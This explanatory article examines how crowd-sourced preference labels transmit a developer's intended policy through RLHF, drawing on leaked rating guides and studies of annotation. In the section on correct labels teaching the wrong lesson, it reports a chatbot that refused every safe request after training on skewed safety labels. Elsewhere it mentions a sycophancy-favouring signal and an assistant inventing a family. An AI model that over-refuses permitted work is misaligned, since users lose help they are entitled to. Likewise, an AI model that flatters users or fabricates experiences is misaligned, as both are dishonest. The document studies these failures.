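# How faithfully crowd-sourced preference labels carry a developer's intended policy

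## What do people who rate AI answers do, and how do their ratings reach the model?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to judge their models' answers, and then train the models on those judgements. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns from a huge body of human writing to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. That makes it fluent, but not truthful or even responsive to the question, since human writing contains plenty of falsehood and evasion to imitate. To make the model a useful assistant, the developer has to add information about which answers it wants, and much of that information comes from people who read answers and mark the better ones.

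In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant technique, into four steps. First, people rank several answers to the same prompt by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. If more than one person judged the same answers, the developer then combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Next, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to score any answer by the same criterion. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the human comparisons.

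A developer's policy is the behaviour it intends for the model, whether or not anyone has written it down. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out what it is aiming for. Raters are the people paid to judge answers, though many papers call them annotators or labellers. They work from labelling instructions, which include text, examples and answers to questions about how to judge. Each verdict they record is a preference label.

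The workforce has grown a great deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. The researchers chose them with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. A group of 40 can ask the people who decided the policy about hard cases, but most raters in a group of ten thousand cannot, so far more depends on the written instructions.

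### Inside one rating project

The most detailed recent account of the work, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and real prompts, and on a worker's testimony. It describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' conversations for OpenAI. Only the technology news site 404 Media has reported the material first-hand, and other press accounts retell its article. OpenAI supported part of the story when it told the site that it runs conversations through a filter for personal information before they reach the contractors.

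A contractor on Project Lily picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, and sometimes also the whole conversation or a summary of the user's past activity with the chatbot. The contractor writes down what they believe the user was asking for, then rates and criticises a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which relays the 404 Media report, gives the scale as one to seven.

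The written summary of the user's intent is useful because the rater is not the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that a rater may misunderstand what the user meant, having only the prompt to go on. A summary at least shows how the rater understood the prompt, so a reviewer can tell whether the rater misread the question or misjudged the answer.

Under one guide that Cox quotes, a good answer gives accurate help that fits the user's intent, in a style that is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Raters also mark down flattery, overuse of emojis and invented personal experience. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* relays the examples for the last rule: the model may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". According to the same article, raters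 flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and one rater complained that the guidelines keep changing. The work reportedly pays more than $50 an hour.

Other contractors check the raters' work, including for AI use. The raters' contracts forbid it, and Cox found several people who had lost their jobs over it. Developers and researchers, however, openly use language models for part of the judging. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes how models are now used as annotators and judges in tasks that people used to do. A language model that judges answers against written rules in place of a human rater is called an AI grader.

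### From a rule to a label

The rule about invented experience can illustrate the whole process. Suppose a user asks how to stop a risotto turning gluey, and the model produces two answers with the same sound advice. Answer A opens with "I found some information on this" and sets out the steps. Answer B opens with "As a chef, I like to" and is livelier to read.

The people who decide how ChatGPT should behave start with a policy that it should not claim personal experiences it has not had. The policy covers cooking, bereavement, parenthood and many situations nobody has thought of yet. The labelling instructions reduce it to a sentence and a few examples. For this pair of answers, the examples happen to be enough. They rule out the answer that claims to come from a chef, and the people who set the policy would choose answer A.

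Many answers fall between these examples. A third answer, C, opens with "I always find that risotto rewards patience". This could be a turn of phrase, like "I found some information", or a claim to have cooked risotto. The rater has to decide which it is while also considering the other half of the guide, which asks for warmth. A rater who gives weight to warmth may accept C, and a tired one may accept B as well.

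The rater then enters a verdict, which leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. The entry in the dataset looks the same whether the rater chose A because of the rule, because A was shorter, or because it was on the left. How much of the reasoning is lost depends on the form of the label.

In the simplest form of rating, the rater chooses between two answers. The rater doesn't have to say how good either answer is, but as a result the choice doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was, why it was better, or whether it was any good. If both risotto answers had recommended washing the rice after cooking, the rater would still have chosen one.

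A score on a scale keeps some of that information. If a rater gives A a 6 and B a 3, the developer can see that the rater thought A good and B mediocre. But the numbers have no fixed meaning. One rater's 5 may be another's 4, and a rater may give a 6 to two answers they could easily have ranked. The score also doesn't show which fault lowered it. For that reason, when Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, they collected an overall score from 1 to 7 along with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the answer followed the instruction and whether it made things up. The written criticisms in Project Lily can supply the same detail, if someone uses them.

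Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually come from users. Each click rates a single answer without comparing it to another or showing how good or bad it was, and only some users bother to click. Users also rate without labelling instructions, so the person who asked about risotto may well enjoy the chef and click thumbs-up without ever having heard of a rule against him. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

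### From labels to a score

Nobody can rate every answer a chatbot will ever give, so the developer needs a way to extend the labels to answers no rater has seen. The reward model does this. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r, and training sets those numbers so that they predict the raters' choices. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

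P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, meaning raters would be expected to prefer A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

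Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. For each label, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If 100 raters judge the risotto pair and 73 choose A, the total is lowest when A leads by about 1. If 90 choose A, it is lowest when A leads by about 2.2. The split among raters therefore determines the gap between the scores, and the 27 raters who chose B have the same effect on it whether they were careless, read the rule differently or liked the chef.

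The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons alone can show that one answer beats another but not that either is good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they set it so that answers written by their own contractors scored 0 on average. They also gathered comparisons more efficiently by having each contractor rank between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

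Their reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raters in the training group agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little more for a reward model to predict. Still, the scores used to train the chatbot are estimates of what raters would choose, and the raters' choices are themselves estimates of what the policy requires.

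### From the score to behaviour

Raters take no part in the last stage of training. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The chatbot answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training procedure made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Without a correction, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for straying from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3β points.

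If training works as intended, the label on the risotto pair also affects conversations that have nothing to do with cooking. When a user writes about a death in the family, for example, the model does not claim to know what that is like, even though no rater ever judged that conversation. Errors can spread in the same way. If the penalised answers all happen to be written in the first person, in the voice of a chef, a nurse or a grieving friend, the reward model could mark down "I" in general. The trained model would then also stop saying "I found some information", which the rule expressly allows.

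Raters' labels are only part of what shapes a current model. OpenAI describes combining reward signals from a variety of sources, which bear on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The result depends on how these signals are weighted, so even when raters apply a rule perfectly, a conflicting signal with more weight can keep the model from learning it.

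### Terms for measuring the loss

*Fidelity* is the share of labels that match the label the policy's writers would choose for the same case after thinking it over. If the writers reviewed 100 labelled pairs and agreed with 80 of the labels, fidelity would be 80%. Developers can estimate it with gold items, which are test cases whose correct label the writers have set in advance.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements give the same result, whether they come from one rater or several. A rater who picks A today and again next month, having forgotten the pair, is reliable on that pair. Coyne lists agreement between raters and agreement with the designers' gold labels as two separate ways to check annotations. If every rater chose the chef, for example, reliability on that pair would be perfect even though fidelity would be zero.

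*Validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A Project Lily score may be a valid measure of tone but a poor measure of truth, because raters reportedly flag only obvious mistakes. Fidelity is validity when the thing to be captured is the judgment the policy's authors would reach after careful thought.

*Random error* has no consistent direction. One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox about sometimes paying no attention and choosing at random. Pooling several raters' labels corrects for this fairly well. If five raters each get a pair right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

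*Systematic error* biases raters in the same direction, as when most of them find the chef charming. If each of five raters has only a 40% chance of choosing answer A, the majority chooses it about 32% of the time, so adding raters makes the result worse.

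## Whose judgement is a label supposed to express?

If most raters prefer the chef's risotto advice, the developer can call that an error only because it treats its own policy as the standard. Someone else could say that the raters have taught the developer something about what people like, or that the developer has no right to overrule them. Coyne calls these three views of the raters' role extension, evidence and authority. He finds all three in the research on training from human preferences, though researchers mostly don't defend them or distinguish between them.

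On the extension view, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so a rater should give the verdict the designers would give. If the designers disagree with a label, they can change it, because the label was only an attempt to predict their verdict.

On the evidence view, raters give designers information the designers don't already have. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find a song lyric offensive. A designer who disagrees with a label therefore has to consider that the rater may be right.

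On the authority view, the raters' decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not the decision is correct. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". He doubts that a lone contractor gains this authority by taking the job. The raters would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would probably have to consent to follow them, which it could show by how it sets up the role.

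### How the purpose changes the project

Each view requires a different kind of rating project. The table gives Coyne's recommendations, with the evidence view split in two because facts and community opinions need different treatment.

| What raters provide | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | How to check labels | How to pool labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels and with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
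| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid both the designers' labels and agreement scores | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Avoid both the designers' labels and agreement scores | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

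How a developer should treat disagreement among labellers depends on whose judgement the labels are supposed to express. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about a song, one of which quotes an offensive lyric, and 60 prefer the answer that leaves it out. If they are standing in for the designers, the developer only needs to know which answer the policy favours, and the minority is noise. But if the labels are meant to show what the public thinks, the 60–40 split is the result the developer needs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split puts the two scores about 0.4 apart. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict, the pair looks the same as one on which all 100 people agreed, and training pushes the scores much further apart.

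Fidelity is the natural test under extension, but it can mislead under the other views. Suppose the designers think an answer gives a safe dose for a child, and nine out of ten pharmacists mark it as dangerous. Under a fidelity test, all nine of those labels count as mistakes, even though the project hired pharmacists because the designers don't know about doses. For community opinion, a better test is whether the split among raters matches the split in the population. For authority, the test is whether the developer chose the panel fairly and then followed its decision.

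Designers may, however, want their policy to follow someone else's judgement. If they want the chatbot to give only doses that a pharmacist would accept, then their considered verdict is the pharmacists' verdict. Coyne allows for this as an exception to his general rule that extension and evidence don't mix. The designers should then recruit raters who know about medicine rather than ones who think like designers. Fidelity remains the right test, as long as pharmacists help to write the gold items.

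Coyne sees no similar way to combine extension with authority. If a developer picks raters for agreeing with it and overrules them when they don't, they lack the independence that would have given their decisions authority. Authority is easier to combine with evidence. He borrows the political philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, whose verdict people have reason to accept both because juries tend to get things right and because the court chose the jurors at random.

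### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

Researchers who label text for other purposes had already drawn a similar distinction. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) separate prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief set out in guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own. A social media company that wants software to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation roughly matches what Coyne calls extension, and descriptive annotation roughly matches what Coyne calls evidence about a community's views.

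Disagreement between raters means different things depending on whether they are applying a shared standard or giving their own opinions. Under a shared standard, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear or incomplete, and the project has to find out which. If raters are giving their own opinions, the disagreement may be exactly what the project set out to record. It may also come from a rater's slip, which researchers can't easily detect without a correct label to compare against. Questions of fact fall between these cases because someone must be wrong, but the designers may be the ones who are.

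Raters seldom note which guideline they relied on, which makes the cause of a disagreement harder to find. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters report the relevant guidelines with each label. That would at least show whether two raters applied different rules or read the same rule differently.

Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20, all of whom labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The other two said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, but the second group had detailed guidelines and the third had only a short definition.

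Members of the group with detailed guidelines agreed with each other on 93.7% of posts on average, compared with 73.9% in the group giving personal opinions and 72.5% in the group with the short definition. The last two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Asking people to apply a standard therefore had little effect unless the standard was explained in detail. People given only a sentence or two seem to have used their own views.

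That result is encouraging for a developer that wants raters to follow its policy, but the experiment measured agreement among raters rather than agreement with whoever wrote the guidelines. Detailed guidelines that misstated the policy could have produced the same 93.7%. Labelling a short post as hateful or not is also a narrower task than choosing between two chatbot answers that differ in accuracy, tone and length.

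### Asking about the facts and asking about the rule

A developer that only wants its own policy applied still has to decide what to ask raters. Suppose its rule is that answers must not claim personal experience. The developer could ask raters whether an answer makes such a claim and then apply the rule itself, or it could ask them whether the answer breaks the rule. The two questions ought to produce the same labels.

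Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they don't. They made up four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or snippets of text. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

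Some participants never saw the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of them. Others read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition, giving 40,000 judgements per condition for each code.

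People who judged whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than the fact-finders' answers implied. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The gap was significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and for 63% of the meals that had divided the fact-finders most. Participants who knew they were judging a violation were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features.

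Knowing the setting does not fully explain why people judging the rule gave different labels. An outfit that is modest at a party may be revealing in an office, so the researchers ran a third condition in which fact-finders learned the setting but not the rule. In all four settings, their labels still differed significantly from those of the people judging violations. It also didn't matter whether the researchers asked about "violation" or "compliance", or whether participants gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

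Classifiers trained on the factual labels were worse at predicting people's judgements of violation than classifiers trained on those judgements, and more often reported violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. If so, the gap between judging what an answer contains and judging whether it breaks a rule may be smaller for chatbot answers, since marking one down gets nobody into trouble. Comparing two answers may shrink the gap further, because a rater who is lenient towards both can still rank them correctly. Leniency remains a problem when only one answer is doubtful. A rater might agree that "I always find that risotto rewards patience" claims personal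 experience, and still let it pass when asked whether it breaks a rule against such claims.

The researchers treat the direct judgement of violation as the better target, because automated systems of this kind are supposed to reproduce human judgement. For a developer's policy, the target is the verdict that the policy's writers would reach. If they would also let the risotto line pass, the developer should ask raters whether the rule was broken. If they want the rule applied strictly, asking whether the feature is present may bring the labels closer to the policy. The writers can test both wordings by judging a sample of cases themselves and checking which one brings raters' answers closer to their own.

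Röttger and colleagues asked both of their main groups of raters to say what a post was, rather than whether its writer had broken a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore count both of Röttger's approaches as factual. Detailed guidelines can make raters consistent without removing the difference between describing a post and judging whether its writer broke a rule.

### Two projects from 2022

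Two of the first large projects to train chatbots on human preferences published their papers within weeks of each other, and their designers described the raters' role in nearly opposite ways. Ouyang and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", since they had written the raters' instructions and answered their questions. They said they were also aligning to the preferences of the raters and, through the prompts, of OpenAI's customers.

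Their screening test fits that description. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75% agreement as a rough cutoff for each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7 with a rough cutoff of 6. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

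But the policy that raters had to extend changed. When they labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. A rater who had learned the first set of priorities perfectly would have given some wrong labels under the second.

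In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to test the training method without prescribing what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". The workers talked with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

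Anthropic's researchers began with workers on Mechanical Turk and looked closely at the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who write well also judge well. They didn't select anyone for agreeing with them, and later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller set of carefully checked labels. Coyne classes this project as evidence and InstructGPT as extension.

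Anthropic's crowdworkers had more guidance than "as they see fit" suggests. The researchers wrote to the regular workers daily on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them. The helpfulness task also linked to a page of worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant replies that it has three cats, two dogs and a son called Cody who is the real expert. The researchers marked this reply as misleading and dishonest because an AI assistant has no pets or son, so even a crowdworker who liked the reply knew that the researchers disapproved of it.

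### Testing the projects for contradictions

Coyne describes three ways a project can go wrong by confusing the roles. The first is self-defeat, where parts of the project work against each other. He accuses the InstructGPT team of a minor case because it tested candidates on sensitive speech and asked which groups they could judge for, which suggests it was looking for independent expertise. The test is weak support for the charge, because the researchers scored it against their own labels, as extension requires. The question about groups supports it better, but researchers whose own policy was to avoid offending many kinds of people would also have good reason to want raters who knew those people.

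He makes the same criticism of Anthropic's Slack channel, which mixed the researchers' judgement into the workers', though he grants that this may have been necessary in practice. The harm depends on what the researchers told workers. They warned workers in the instructions that the assistant had no internet access and often made up web addresses. Workers need that information to judge well and can use it without giving up their independence. Telling workers that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, however, settles a question they were supposed to answer for themselves.

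Fragmentation happens when unclear instructions leave raters to choose their own role, so that some follow the company, some follow their conscience and some guess what the public thinks. Coyne's example is the line telling InstructGPT raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The line is as vague as he says on its own, but the instructions also defined each word, with examples, and explained which should win in a conflict. The end of the instructions supports his criticism better. There, the researchers told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A rater who follows that advice is judging as a customer rather than on OpenAI's behalf.

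Anthropic's labels were more likely to mix different standards, since its researchers invited workers to use their own definitions of "helpful". That can be useful if the aim is to record a range of opinion, but Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item. Around 20 people supplied most of Anthropic's early data, so its labels couldn't show how the public understands "helpful". InstructGPT's labels couldn't either, since each comparison usually had just one rater.

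Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He doesn't test the idea but calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way raters approach their work. The Twitter experiment gives the idea some support, since people who had only a brief definition disagreed about as much as people giving their own opinions.

Misattribution is a mismatch between how a developer describes the raters' role and how the project worked. Coyne considers it especially serious because a company that says it deferred to experts or the public can appear less responsible for what its chatbot does, even if it kept control throughout.

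InstructGPT does well on this test. In its public account of the project, OpenAI named the raters and researchers as the people whose preferences the models followed, and said that this didn't guarantee alignment with any broader group. Bai and colleagues are more open to the charge. They wrote that crowdworkers' common sense had defined helpful and harmless behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with Cody and the rules on politeness. But they also hedged the claim and published the worked examples in an appendix, so their fault is in emphasis.

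Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness against written principles. Coyne counts the choice of principles as extension, because the designers make it. When the language model interprets the principles in a given case, it draws on an enormous amount of human writing, which he counts as a kind of evidence. In a later variant, a representative outside group chooses the principles, and the language model extends that group's judgement instead of the developer's.

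### Should raters' own values count?

The argument for giving raters a say starts from how many people a chatbot affects. Under extension, a handful of designers decide how it treats everyone, which Coyne thinks risks elitism and paternalism. The designers may also miss harms that are obvious to the people who suffer them. Ouyang and colleagues similarly wrote that developers may want to give more weight to raters from a minority group when the text mostly affects that group. Bai and colleagues thought researchers alone shouldn't decide how chatbots behave. They suggested an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a shared set of preference labels, with a wider part of society involved in running it.

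A developer can reply that if the chatbot gives dangerous advice or insults someone, the public will blame the company, not an anonymous contractor. Coyne takes this argument seriously because extension keeps responsibility with the developer, while the other two views divide it and may leave nobody clearly accountable. He adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products speak, especially in their style.

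Being accountable doesn't make the developer right, though. A company that is accountable for its chatbot's medical advice has more reason to listen to pharmacists. Accountability is a stronger argument against giving others the authority to decide, because the developer would then have to follow a decision it thought mistaken and take the blame for it.

This objection applies even more strongly to the raters that developers actually hire. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. None of the 28 regular Anthropic workers who answered a survey said they were 55 or older. Nobody chose either group to represent the public, and neither company agreed to be bound by its raters' decisions. The democratic argument is therefore a reason to recruit a different panel, but not to defer to existing contractors when they depart from the policy.

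Coyne himself would assign different questions to different people. Designers can decide whether the chatbot sounds excited or neutral, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. Experts should judge medical doses, and a sample of the community should judge offensiveness. He would let a representative panel decide whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Someone would still have to decide how much each set of labels counts when they conflict, and Coyne points out that developers could also give that decision to designers, experts or the public.

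## How much of the policy survives the labelling instructions?

When a developer wants raters to apply its own policy, most of them will learn that policy only from the labelling instructions, which may not convey all of it. The writers may omit a rule or word it so loosely that it has several readings. Two rules may conflict with no stated priority between them. The document may also be too long for anyone to keep in mind while reading two answers.

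### A hotline number that works in one country

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's raters ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some raters preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The researchers cite this as an example of raters falling back on their own judgement when instructions leave too much unsaid.

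The policy in the paper asks for an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state and a refusal to describe methods. An answer can do both and still give a user in Lagos an American phone number. The mistake is easy to make, because many people would want to give a number to someone in danger, and a rater living in the United States might not notice that the number is local. The need for a rule matching the number to the user's location is obvious once someone has seen such a case, but the people writing the instructions had to think of it beforehand.

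Mu and colleagues report what the raters preferred, but not what a model learned from those preferences. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an idea of how the preference could reach users. Suppose two answers are equally kind and differ only in that one includes the US number, and 70 of 100 raters choose that one. The reward model fits those labels best by scoring it about 0.85 higher. If the prompts rarely mention where the user lives, nothing in the text ties the higher score to Americans, so the reward model will tend to favour the number in any conversation about self-harm.

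The developer then trains the chatbot against those scores, with a penalty, weighted by β, for departing from the starting model. If training converges, it multiplies the odds of including the number by e^(0.85/β). With β at 0.5, the odds rise more than fivefold. A model that used to give the number in 20% of these answers would now give it in about 58%, as often to a user in Lagos as to one in Chicago.

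Asking five raters about each pair wouldn't correct the error, because it is systematic. Adding a sentence to the instructions would improve only future labels. According to Mu and colleagues, such fixes often mean relabelling old data or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive.

### When correct labels teach the wrong lesson

Another gap in the instructions did more damage, and it could do so without any rater misjudging an answer. The researchers had two written policies. One sorted requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm into categories. The other specified whether each category called for a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or full compliance. Some requests that called for compliance, such as classifying a hateful text rather than writing one, were close to those that called for refusal.

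The raters knew both policies and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each prompt, they collected four answers from a model and scored them from 1 to 7. Where the policy called for a brief refusal, the raters gave a perfect refusal a 7, a wordy one a lower score, and an answer with forbidden content a 1.

The instructions called for a varied set of answers to each prompt, but didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should have a refusal among their four answers. Only a third did, so the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. Although these safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, the model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers, and the chatbot trained on it refused every safe request in the test set.

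Even if fidelity in that dataset had been 100%, the chatbot would still have refused to classify a hateful post, because raters had judged too few refusals of safe requests. Fidelity covers only the answers that raters judged, so rechecking the labels one at a time would not have revealed this problem.

The researchers repaired the data by hand, adding a refusal to the set of answers for every safe prompt. Team members then judged the retrained chatbot's answers without knowing which model had produced them. They found no forbidden content, but the chatbot still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with about 2% for a chatbot trained without the safety labels.

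Mu and colleagues had some reason to emphasize the weaknesses of human labels, because they were proposing a rival method in which an AI grader checks answers against short rules. But here they blame their own instructions rather than the raters.

### Vague words

The researchers asked for diverse answers to each prompt, but later had to explain even the word "diverse" and give concrete examples. They reviewed a sample of labels every week to look for misunderstandings like this.

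The words in a safety policy are usually harder to apply than "diverse". According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a rater given a principle such as "avoid harm" has to interpret the user's request, work out how the principle applies to it, and resolve any conflict with other principles before choosing an answer. Two raters can disagree at any of these steps and both believe they followed the instructions.

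Definitions can narrow the meaning of a word, although a short one had little effect in the Twitter experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Even a rater who knows exactly what "helpful" and "harmless" mean may not know which should take priority when they conflict. InstructGPT's raters had a stated order of priority, but raters without one have to choose their own.

### Who decides when principles conflict?

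Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much room raters have to use their own judgement and how they use it. They borrow "discretion" from law, where judges must weigh conflicting principles against each other.

The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project that drew on public input, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers in two preference datasets, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o model decide which answer better followed each principle, or whether there was no clear difference. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

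- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other. The principles settle the matter and the rater has no discretion.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other. Suggesting an aspirin may be more helpful, for example, while suggesting a doctor better follows a principle of referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer, so the rater can choose for any reason at all.

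In one illustration of consensus, three principles agree that "911" is a better answer than advice to call the emergency telephone number. But a user in France would need 112, so the hotline mistake can persist even when every principle agrees.

The two datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, and the harmlessness part of the data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs, and in those pairs the label depends on which principle the rater puts first.

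Buyl and colleagues define a measure called *supremacy* to find out which principles raters put first. They take all the pairs on which two principles conflict and calculate how often the label matches each principle. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict on 100 pairs and raters side with avoiding harm on 80, its supremacy over helpfulness is 0.8. The researchers then give each principle a weight, using the same logistic formula that links raters' choices to reward scores. For these two principles alone, the weights would differ by about 1.4.

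For Anthropic's crowdworkers, "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty" had the highest weights. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" had low weights, which makes sense for people whose task was to spot harm. No principle won every time. A developer that wanted free speech to count for more could have learned from these weights, but not from its own list of principles, that its raters disagreed with it.

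Buyl and colleagues call a label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus among the 21 principles. They found that 28.9% of labels in Anthropic's data were arbitrary, compared with between 14% and 20% in the Peking University data, depending on whether raters had judged safety, helpfulness or overall quality. These figures don't show how often raters broke their instructions, because the principles weren't their instructions. The study also used GPT-4o to determine the consensus, and GPT-4o's own labels went against it less than 1% of the time. A consensus can also be just one principle favouring an answer while the other 20 favour neither. Some of the arbitrary labels are surely mistakes, but the study can't separate them from sensible judgements about things the principles don't mention.

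The weights can also show whether raters' priorities reach a model. The researchers ranked the 21 principles for each model and counted how many of the 210 possible pairs were in the opposite order to the raters' ranking. Two reward models that the researchers trained on Anthropic's data reversed 14% and 21% of the pairs. Two language models trained against those reward models reversed 71% and 44%.

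The last stage of training barely changed the rankings of the same two language models, although it appears at first to cause most of the damage. They had already reversed 69% and 39% of the pairs before that stage began. Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to pass raters' priorities on to a language model.

The test may be partly to blame. The researchers asked each language model to choose between two answers instead of examining the answers it wrote. The model furthest from the raters, Llama-3 8B, went against the consensus on about two thirds of the relevant pairs in Anthropic's data. That is worse than guessing, which suggests the model may have been unable to do the task. A model could write answers that fit the raters' priorities and still be poor at comparing answers it is given.

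### Longer text and better examples

A developer that finds gaps in its instructions will usually write more. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) tested whether that works in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*. They asked 708 Mechanical Turk workers and 156 employees of four professional labelling companies to outline the instruments in 234 images from keyhole surgery. Each person saw one of three sets of instructions. The shortest had 168 words, the next had 446 and added counterexamples and uncommon cases, and the longest had 961 and added pictures.

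More than doubling the text made no significant difference to the quality of the outlines. The version with pictures cut the odds of a severe error, such as missing an instrument completely, by 63% compared with the shortest text. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, where instruments crossed or the light was poor.

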